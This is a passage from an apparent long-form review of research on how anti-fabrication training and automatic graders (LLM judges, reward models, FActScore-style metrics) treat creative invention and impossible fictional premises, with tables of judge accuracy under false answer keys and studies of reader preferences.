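Another way to look for a trade-off is to train models for creativity and see what gets worse. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game. One player gives a single-word clue that should lead teammates to certain words on a board and away from the others. "Platform", for example, could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". The reward was the share of target words guessed, minus the share of wrong words guessed and the share of guesses that weren't on the board. Typicality bias had no direct role in this reward, because it came from the game's outcome rather than human preferences.

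The largest, 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, though mostly by small amounts. Its score for longer stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 67% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 61% to 59% on a set of difficult science questions. It barely changed on two other mathematics tests. The smaller models showed nearly the opposite pattern. The smallest improved from 43% to 57% on the mathematics competition, but used only half as many different words when asked to list unrelated ones.

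This is weak evidence that creativity reduces accuracy. The larger model's drop amounts to only four of the competition's 30 problems. Deshpande and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on a task without word association, so the training method may have caused the drop, not the game. They also measured reasoning, not fabrication, so the larger model may not have become any more likely to make things up.

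The result that may matter more for fiction comes from a puzzle that involves sorting 16 words into four groups. The larger model put a word in more than one group 17 times after training, up from 7 before. The difference in overall puzzle scores almost disappeared when the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and they blame overthinking. If such training does make models worse at following rules, it could also make them worse at keeping to a premise, even if their ideas become more original.

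### What developers can do about fabrication

The effect on invention seems to depend on how developers reduce fabrication. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods that work while a model is writing, without further training:

- **Chain of Verification** has the model draft an answer, ask itself questions to check the draft, and then revise it. This made the wording of two Llama models' stories about 5–8% more varied, and that of a Mistral model's stories about 2% more varied.
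- **DoLa** favours words whose probability rises between an early layer of the model and the last one. It made the wording of stories less varied, by up to about 8% for the smallest model and 2–3% for the others.
- **Retrieval** gives the model relevant documents to consult. The researchers tested this only on programming, where it made little difference to how original the solutions were.

These results are evidence against the idea that every method of reducing fabrication makes writing less creative, though varied wording doesn't show that a model will invent what it is asked to invent. Discouraging unlikely words everywhere will probably make fiction more predictable, but checking specific claims may not, as long as a story is checked against its own world.

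Even if invention and fabrication share components, developers may be able to separate them. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied a similar problem: making models more truthful weakened their refusals of harmful requests. They traced this to components that handled both, then separated the relevant features and protected the refusals during further training. Nobody has yet shown that this works for invention, but it suggests that the overlap Glazer and colleagues found may not be a permanent limit.

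None of these studies trained a model against fabrication and then measured whether it kept to impossible premises in fiction. Until one does, developers have no good reason to assume that this training must make fiction more realistic, but they should include fiction requests when they test for side effects. Lowering the temperature for all requests would be a poor substitute for this training because it wouldn't teach the model when to invent.

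## Do automatic graders mark answers down for contradicting what they know?

Training can teach a model when to invent only if the grader can distinguish invention that the prompt allows from a mistake. Suppose an LLM judge marks down answer A, in which rain runs up the streets to a lake on the summit, because water flows downhill. Training on that judge's scores would teach a model to drop the premise. A test that used those scores could rank answer B, where the slope is an optical illusion, above answer A, the story the user asked for.

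Automatic graders might mark answers down for contradicting what they know, because they are language models, and language models sometimes drop a false premise when they write. Researchers have mainly tested graders by giving them a false answer key to factual questions and checking whether they follow the key or what they learned in training.

### Grading with a false key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 LLM judges on four collections of questions. The test works like this:

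1. Take a question and its true answer. One item asks what Iceland is made up of a series of, and the answer is volcanoes.
2. Choose a false answer to serve as a second key, in this case glaciers.
3. Write two full-sentence answers, one naming volcanoes and the other naming glaciers.
4. Have the judge grade both sentences with the true key, then grade both again with the false one.

The judge should pass whichever sentence matches the key in its prompt, so when the key is "glaciers", it should pass the false sentence and fail the true one.

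Lee and colleagues calculated a judge's accuracy separately for each key:

accuracy = right verdicts / (2 × number of questions)

The 2 is there because the judge grades two sentences per question. The *gap* is the accuracy with true keys minus the accuracy with false ones. A judge that always followed the key would have a gap of zero.

The false keys were mainly of two kinds. For a *random swap*, the researchers took an answer of the same type from another question in the collection. For a *plausible swap*, they had GPT-5 write a believable mistake. For a question about who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 World Cup, the true answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, and the random swap was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

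These are the results for five of the judges on SciQ, a collection of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with true keys | Accuracy with random false keys | Gap for random swaps (points) | Gap for plausible swaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
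| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The first three judges did very badly with random false keys. The reasoning version of Qwen, which works through a problem before it answers, did much better, and GPT-5 was almost unaffected. Plausible false keys lowered all five judges' scores less than random ones did. Size alone didn't help. With random false keys, Qwen-2.5 scored 35.1% at 72 billion parameters and 57.2% at 7 billion.

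### Two kinds of error

An accuracy near 50% looks like guessing, but a judge can also get it by failing every sentence. A judge that ignored the false key and graded by the real world would score 0%. Lee and colleagues also reported the verdicts on true and false sentences separately, which shows what each judge was doing. These are the figures for random false keys on SciQ:

| Judge | False sentences passed (they matched the key) | True sentences failed (they contradicted the key) |
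|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

An ideal judge would score 100% in both columns. GPT-4o failed most sentences, whether true or false. Llama came closer to grading by real-world facts, passing 58% of the true sentences and only 30% of the false ones, although only the false ones matched the answer key.

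The first column matters more for fiction. A story that keeps its premise is like a false sentence that matches the answer key, because both are untrue but follow the instructions. GPT-4o marked 86% of these false sentences wrong, while GPT-5 marked about 1% wrong.

The reasoning version of Qwen mostly made the opposite error. It rarely failed false sentences that matched the key, but it passed a quarter of the true sentences that contradicted the key. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, passed 76% of them. In fiction, the equivalent would be giving answer B full marks for restoring ordinary rivers. A judge could therefore favour realism without marking invention down, and a study that looked only for low scores on inventive stories would miss this bias.

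### Does stored knowledge cause the errors?

Lee and colleagues ran a control to test whether judges simply have trouble with altered keys. They asked each judge the questions, selected those where its answer differed from the collection's, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped key. The gap nearly vanished, so judges can follow an altered key when it matches their own answer.

The control is imperfect because the original key contradicts the judge's own answer on these questions. If the judge always favoured its own beliefs over the key, it should have done worse with the original key, but it apparently did about as well with either key. A likely reason is that the judge tends to get these questions wrong, so its beliefs about them are weak.

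Other results also suggest that the strength of the belief matters. The gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and larger when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. Few beliefs are firmer than that water flows downhill, so on this evidence a judge should find an uphill river hard to grade.

However, random swaps often produce nonsense as well as falsehood. One of them made Bing Russell, an American actor, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that fails such an answer may do so because it makes no sense as a reply. Lee and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that accuracy fell less on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, where swapping one person's name for another still leaves a sensible answer. The uphill town is impossible but makes sense, so results for random swaps probably overstate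 how badly a judge would treat it.

### Telling the judge to follow the key

The standard prompt told judges to compare each answer with a "gold target" but didn't warn them that the target might be false. A human marker who found "glaciers" in an answer key might also assume that somebody had made a mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. These are the gaps on SciQ, in percentage points:

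| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the key, even if it differs from the judge's own knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples that include false keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Request to reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Request to reason several times, then take the majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction removed less than a third of the gap for random swaps. Asking for reasoning improved verdicts on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In every case, the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the answer key. In the Mowgli case, it noted that the answer repeated an "incorrect entity", named Shere Khan as the real enemy, and marked the answer wrong.

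A better prompt might still work for fiction. None of the prompts gave the judge a reason for the false key, and an unexplained falsehood looks like an error. A judge of stories can be told that the falsehood is a premise, for example that the user asked for a town where water flows uphill. GPT-4o was also one of the worst affected judges, so the remedies might work better on others.

### Newer judges and invented facts

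Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, describe a similar grading error by GPT-4o. A passage claimed that people can treat most toothaches at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question asked whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer was "yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o failed the answer because the advice was wrong and possibly harmful. Training to avoid dangerous advice could explain this verdict just as well as stored knowledge could.

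On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be even less reliable judges, because conflicting passages badly affected GPT-5.2's answers to questions. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's results with false keys suggest the opposite.

Judges seem to overrule true answer keys much less often. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one such case, about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. Even there, the answer the judge passed was correct on another reading of the question.

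Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer judges on invented material in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They collected local facts about Czechia and Slovakia and made two false versions. The counterfactual version swapped real names and other details around, while the fictional version used invented ones. Nine models turned the data into sentences, and LLM judges scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reported the data. The judges' prompt didn't identify which version the data came from.

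The researchers also scored 648 of the texts themselves. Their main judge, Kimi K3, gave higher scores than they did on every version: 0.35 points higher for texts based on true data, 0.25 for fictional data and 0.16 for counterfactual data. Because both scored the same texts, differences in writing quality can't explain why the gap varied. Relative to the researchers, Kimi therefore favoured texts based on true data, but by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

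This test was easy to pass, because a judge can't mark down a contradiction it doesn't notice. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the judges which sentences were true and which were counterfactual, Kimi called 44% of the true sentences counterfactual, and DeepSeek V4 Pro called 45% of the counterfactual ones true. Still, neither model was harsher than the humans on sentences it believed to be counterfactual. A harder test would contradict something every judge knows, such as which way rivers run.

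The penalty for counterfactual texts varied by judge. Over the full set of matched texts, DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points below the true ones, and Kimi scored them 0.05 points below. Telling DeepSeek which version it was grading raised its scores for counterfactual texts by 0.25 points, but its overall agreement with the humans fell. Labelling material as untrue may therefore make some judges too lenient.

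None of these studies asked a judge to grade a story, but Lee and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. A judge could score two equally good stories, one in which streams flow uphill and one in which they flow downhill, first against a request for uphill water and then against a request for downhill water. Nobody appears to have published such a test with current judges. For now, there is good evidence that some older judges favour stored knowledge over their instructions, but little reason to assume that the best current ones would mark a story down for its premise.

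### Checking a story claim by claim

Some automatic graders would penalise an impossible story even if they worked exactly as intended. *FActScore* (2023) describes a well-known metric that splits a text into *atomic facts*, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. It then checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

score = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

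According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the metric assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

Suppose the uphill story contains these two sentences: "Rain runs up the town's streets to a lake on the summit. Because fresh water freezes at 0 °C, families skate there in January, behind the flood walls." The metric might treat them as follows:

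| Atomic fact | Does Wikipedia support it? | Role in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Rain runs up the town's streets. | No | The premise |
| The rain collects in a lake on the summit. | No | A consequence of the premise |
| Fresh water freezes at 0 °C. | Yes | A real fact that the story keeps |
| Families skate on the lake in January. | No | An ordinary invention |
| The lake has flood walls. | No | A consequence of the premise |

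The score is 1 out of 5, or 20%. The premise and each consequence the writer works out from it count as errors, so developing the premise further would lower the score.

Now suppose the writer explains the uphill flow as an illusion: "The town's streets only seem to slope upwards. Gravity hills are optical illusions, and water flows downhill." Wikipedia supports the second and third claims but not the first, so the score rises to 67%, even though this version abandons the request.

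The metric penalises all invention, not just the impossible. The skating families could easily exist, but they count as an error too, because no encyclopedia mentions them. A realistic novel about an invented suburb would also score badly. A story that explains its premise away scores better because the explanation brings in real facts.

FActScore was designed for biographies, where an unsupported claim is usually a fault. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that FActScore and SAFE, a similar metric, can unfairly penalise other kinds of writing because they treat every claim as checkable. Their metric extracts only claims that real-world evidence could verify, and it skips fictional stories. Its extractor found 2.08 such claims per sentence in model-written biographies but only 0.03 per sentence in model-written stories, or about one per story. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes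 a faster metric, based on VeriScore, that also leaves out hypotheticals and opinions.

Skipping the fiction doesn't produce a sensible score for it, because VeriScore's formula gives zero to an answer with no supported claims. That is reasonable for factual questions, where it stops a model from scoring well by saying nothing, and Song and colleagues ranked models only on fact-seeking tasks. But a developer who ran the metric on answer A might find no errors and still give it the lowest possible score.

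A grader can also be explicitly instructed to penalise impossible content. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM judge that checks a model's continuation of a text. Under this prompt, the judge should not penalise unusual story events if they are "plausible or creatively reasonable", but should count clearly false or impossible statements as hallucinations.

The prompt also accepts anything that the original text supports, so rain that runs uphill should pass if the story has already established it. But the judge might reject a new consequence of that rain. If the model added a mill at the top of the hill, driven by the climbing stream, the judge could call it impossible and still be following its instructions. A judge that followed the instructions more closely would therefore not solve the problem.

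### Creative translations

Literary translation gives more direct evidence about graders and creative work, although a translator departs from a source text rather than from facts. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) compared automatic graders with professional literary translators. It used 27 translations of short passages from poems, short stories and thrillers, made from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. Professionals wrote a third of the translations from scratch and produced another third by correcting machine translations. GPT-4o produced the rest alone.

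The professionals marked errors and also praised solutions they found especially good. GPT-5.2, the judge, marked 15 of the 38 praised solutions as errors, seven of them major. In one case, a Dutch translator had turned "inwardly assenting" into a more idiomatic phrase that means roughly "had to agree tacitly". Compared with the professionals, the judge also tended to find more errors in the human translations and fewer in the machine ones.

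Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased against creative solutions. The figure of 15 out of 38 isn't enough to establish this, because GPT-5.2 marked too many errors in general. It marked 325, about 12 for each passage of roughly 150 words, and the professionals agreed with only 92. It would have marked some praised phrases by chance, and the study gives no comparable rate for ordinary phrases.

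Some of the judge's objections are also defensible. It marked down a Dutch version that turned fifteen feet into five metres, when fifteen feet is about 4.6 metres. A translator may reasonably round the number for Dutch readers, but the conversion is still inaccurate.

GPT-5.2 classed 255 of the 325 errors it reported as failures of accuracy, but the professionals had marked only 73 of those 255 as errors of any kind. This is consistent with GPT-5.2 often misclassifying free renderings as inaccurate.

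Gerrits and colleagues also tested nine automatic metrics, most of which measure how closely a translation resembles a reference version. They compared the scores with the number of *creative shifts*, places where the translator solves a problem by departing from the original. In one, Sally "had emerged from her book" in English but "had lifted her head" in Catalan. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.20, so most of the metrics' scores had little relation to creativity, and a few metrics tended to give creative translations lower scores. The scores matched the professionals' judgments more closely for thrillers than for poems.

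Studies of other translations have found similar problems. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) reports that an LLM-based metric focused mainly on accuracy errors and scored professional translations above those by language models only 9.6% of the time. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a finding that metrics that don't use a reference translation give higher scores to literal versions of idioms.

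A translation judge has good reason to treat departures from the original as likely errors, because a translator is supposed to preserve its meaning. But a story about a town where water flows uphill has to depart from real-world facts to meet the request. Although the judge of such a story has no source text to compare it with, it could make a similar mistake if its instructions listed "accuracy" without specifying whether the story should be accurate to the real world or its own.

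## Do graders of creative writing reward the familiar?

Even without checking any facts, a grader may mark a strange story down because of a bias towards familiar writing. People seem to have this bias when they judge ordinary chatbot answers, since they tend to prefer the more typical ones. If reward models and LLM judges have the same bias when they grade fiction, post-training could make stories more alike.

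Such a grader wouldn't necessarily favour realism. It might reward a story about the uphill town for its lesson about friendship, whether or not the streams really flowed uphill.

### When neither answer has a mistake

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere tested whether graders can recognise good creative writing when there are no errors to spot. Their collection, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of answers in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres including fiction, poetry and advertising.

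Twenty language models wrote the answers. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

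A grader is right about a pair if it prefers the same answer as the annotators, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested four standard reward models, which output a score directly, and three that write out their reasoning first:

| Reward model | Reasons in words? | English, all genres | English fiction | Chinese, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.5% |
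| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 89.6% | 73.3% |

Across both languages, the standard reward models averaged 52.7%, hardly better than guessing. Reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, an established test that emphasises unsafe answers, factual errors and ignored instructions. The researchers conclude that standard reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and so have little basis for choosing between two answers when neither contains an error.

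That is plausible, but the two tests use different prompts and answers, so the absence of errors may not explain the whole drop. A more direct test would add a factual error to one answer in each WritingPreferenceBench pair and see whether accuracy recovered. The table may also contain a mistake, because AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English scores in at least seven of the eight genres, which is very unlikely for two different models. But leaving one of them out would only raise the average to 53.5%.

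A reward model that consistently preferred familiar writing would score well below 50%, not near it, because in a typical English pair the annotators gave a creative answer a 3 and a competent but predictable one a 2. Most of the standard models seem to have had no consistent preference either way. AceMath's 33.9% on English fiction suggests a preference for the predictable, but this is one of the suspicious figures, and Nvidia built AceMath to grade mathematics.

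Reasoning in words isn't enough to fix the problem. The 81.8% is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score in English, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages. In Chinese, one of them, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, did no better than guessing. The researchers also tested 14 LLM judges, which averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the rest. Something else about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps its training data, must have helped.

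The design can't detect a bias toward realism, because the researchers removed factual differences between the answers. If their filter wrongly flagged impossible premises as factual inconsistencies, it would also have removed some of the strangest stories before grading.

*Beyond Correctness* notes that LitBench, another test of how well graders judge creative writing, uses Reddit upvotes to measure quality. Upvotes partly measure popularity, so a grader that matched them perfectly might still favour familiar writing.

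### Full marks for originality

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an LLM judge with human readers. They took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a dataset of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, and had five language models write another 100. People and the judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, including novelty, surprise and elaboration, without being told who had written them. These are some of the average scores out of 5:

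| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups about equally. The only reliable differences were in elaboration and authenticity, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story full marks on six of those qualities, including originality, so its scores couldn't distinguish an original AI story from a hackneyed one.

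The judge's surprise scores for the human-written stories were also almost unrelated to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). This may be partly because the judge gave nearly all of these stories a 4 or 5 for surprise, which left little variation to correlate. But its creativity scores varied even less, and their correlation with people's was 0.23. Agreement was closest on elaboration, at 0.31.

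The judge's creativity scores may have measured something different from people's. When people rated a story as creative, they also tended to rate it as novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise. A developer who used this judge to find creative stories might therefore get detailed ones.

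Tutone and colleagues also measured how predictable each story was to the model that served as the judge. The judge gave more predictable stories higher scores on all eleven qualities, even novelty and originality. This is the study's most direct evidence that a judge rewards the familiar. But the judge also gave AI-written stories higher scores, perhaps because they were more polished, and AI-written text is usually more predictable to language models. That alone could produce the correlation. To rule this out, the researchers would need to find the same pattern among the human-written stories alone.

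People showed the same tendency more weakly, rating predictable stories as slightly more effective and more elaborate, with correlations of just over 0.2. None of the eleven qualities directly measured whether a story's events could happen, so the study can't show whether the judge or the people preferred realistic stories.

### Does post-training change a judge's taste?

If post-training makes a model's stories more predictable, it might also make the model prefer predictable stories when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

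Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't ask for a verdict. They showed the model two stories labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was "more creative" or "better". They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next word. They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results. Finally, they fitted this equation to each judge's choices:

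p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability that the judge picks a given story over the other, and surprise is the story's average surprisal per token. a is a constant, and c measures any preference for longer stories. The important number is b, which is negative if the judge prefers the more predictable story.

The models' writing became more predictable after post-training, as expected. OLMo-2's stories were 7.7% less surprising after all of its post-training than before, and Zephyr's were 24% less surprising, as measured in each case by a base model from the other family.

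Their preferences hardly changed. When the question was which story was "better", OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 to −0.069. In an average pair, where the stories' surprise differed by 0.40, this raised the more predictable story's advantage from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr's b went from +0.024 to +0.076, so its estimated preference moved slightly toward the less predictable story.

With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out a small effect, such as an increase of 2.7 points for an average pair or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages. Later stories are usually both more polished and more predictable, so a judge that favoured polish would also appear to favour predictability.

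These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tutone and colleagues. A judge could prefer AI-written stories even if post-training didn't cause that preference, and OLMo-2's base model already leaned toward predictable stories. A judge might also favour writing like its own, but Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't detect this because no judge evaluated stories from its own model family.

### The trouble with "creative"

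Before measuring taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. This should be very easy. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story:

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
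| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training (final) | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed the test with either question, but every trained judge failed when the question was about creativity. Most of them usually picked whichever text was labelled A. After training on example answers, Zephyr instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it equated "creative" with "unusual", whether or not the text had any value.

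The question about the "better" story accidentally read "The more better response is Response". Nik Khah and Bahreini corrected the grammar and repeated the check on the two judges trained only on example answers, and both still passed.

Another check may matter more for requests like the uphill town. The judges compared a story written for the prompt with an intact story written for a different prompt. Even when asked which was better, they chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge that often fails to reject a story on the wrong subject is unlikely to penalise answer B for explaining away the uphill water. It could give a high score to a story that ignores the prompt's premise even if it has no preference for realism.

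These models have seven billion parameters each, and the judges developers use today are usually much larger. A leading model would probably have no trouble with scrambled text. But the check takes little effort, and anyone who plans to grade fiction with a small model should run it first.

### Same observations, different choices

LLM judges may also differ in their tastes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute in its overall choices.

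When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the judges weighted the criteria. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When Cao and colleagues estimated a judge's weights from different halves of the data, the results were much the same, so the weights were not just noise.

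If this carries over to fiction, two judges could agree that one answer is more original than another and less like the real world, yet choose different winners. A study of one judge, such as Tutone and colleagues', would then be a poor guide to other judges. But the answers came from general collections of chatbot responses, and judges agreed much less on some attributes. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate. If the answers described an invented town, judges might also disagree about what "accurate" means.

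### What human readers prefer

Judges and reward models learn partly from people, so their preferences may reflect ours. *Bot or not*, by the psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg, tested what readers think of AI-written fiction. Weisberg also led the study in which preschoolers preferred realistic continuations of fantastical stories.

The published version came out in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read and rated one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader whether the author was a person or an AI, but what they said was sometimes false.

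Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also rated AI-written stories about 3% higher when they believed a person had written them. The label alone can therefore change a story's score, which is a good reason to hide the author from human graders.

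Another 905 people read one story of each kind and tried to identify the author. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

Many readers rated the stories, but there were only three on each side, so one weak human story could account for much of the difference. We also can't tell from the ratings why readers preferred ChatGPT's stories. Il Foglio reports that AI-written texts are often easier to understand, which would fit a preference for the familiar, although a story can be easy to understand and still have an unusual plot.

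Other comparisons have similar limits. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia without knowing who wrote them. The AI stories scored slightly higher, but one story can't represent Moravia, let alone human writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used a much broader set of texts, in which AI models and writers with graduate training imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Since the task was to imitate, a preference for the AI texts isn't evidence that readers prefer less inventive writing.

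People may also prefer predictable stories because unpredictable ones are often worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get the final Zephyr model to write pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They first asked it for a story to which it would assign a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories, and the researchers think it fell back on familiar melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.

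Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but it also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs from these two methods without knowing which story was more predictable. In six of the eight, they judged the more predictable story both better and more creative. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic.

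This test was very small and the researchers were the raters, but it points to a problem with many claims of bias. A grader that marks down unpredictable stories may be right to do so if those stories make less sense. To show that it penalises unfamiliarity itself, researchers need unfamiliar stories that people have independently judged good.

### How a biased score could change a model

None of these studies compared stories of equal quality that differed in whether their events could really happen. Tutone et al. measured predictability, which is a form of familiarity, as did Nik Khah and Bahreini. WritingPreferenceBench measured agreement with people about creativity and style, and the reader studies compared human authors with AI ones. The best evidence that a grader can follow real-world facts instead of its instructions still comes from factual questions with false answer keys.

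The two biases would affect training differently. In the earlier example of typicality bias, one round of training at a power of 1.5 raised the odds of a story about a baker rather than a beekeeper from 4:1 to 8:1.

A developer might then train the resulting model again with the same grader. If the grader's standard for what is typical stays fixed, each round adds 0.5 to the power. After three rounds the power is 2.5, the odds are 32 to 1, and the beekeeper's share has fallen from 20% to 3%. If the developer instead replaces the grader each time with one whose standard is the newest model's writing, each round multiplies the power by 1.5. After three rounds the power is about 3.4, the odds are about 108 to 1, and the beekeeper's share is less than 1%.

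These numbers are only illustrations, and they assume that each round limits how far the model moves from its previous version. Still, Nik Khah and Bahreini's results give some reason to expect the slower version, because their judges' taste did not change when their writing did.

A grader can also do harm by having no useful preference. If it gives every AI story 5 out of 5 for originality, its scores can't steer training towards the more original ones, and any other preference it has, perhaps for longer stories, has more influence. When asked which story was more creative, Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges favoured longer stories more strongly after training than before, in both families.

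A typicality bonus would probably favour stories that keep the uphill premise, but a realism bonus would favour stories that explain it away. Suppose a model keeps the premise, as the user asked, in four stories for every one that explains it away, and each round doubles the odds of explaining it away. After three rounds, the model would write two stories like answer B for every one like answer A.

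## How can a test score accuracy and invention separately?

When a story about the uphill town gets a low score, the model may have written it badly, or the grader may have marked it down for its premise. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Writers and graders therefore need their own tests, and each test needs to measure accuracy and invention separately.

Researchers who study logic have faced a similar problem. SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, ran one in 2026 that tested whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by its content. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow. The organisers measured accuracy and, separately, the *content effect*, which is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible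 and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones.

They then combined the two measures to rank the entries. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

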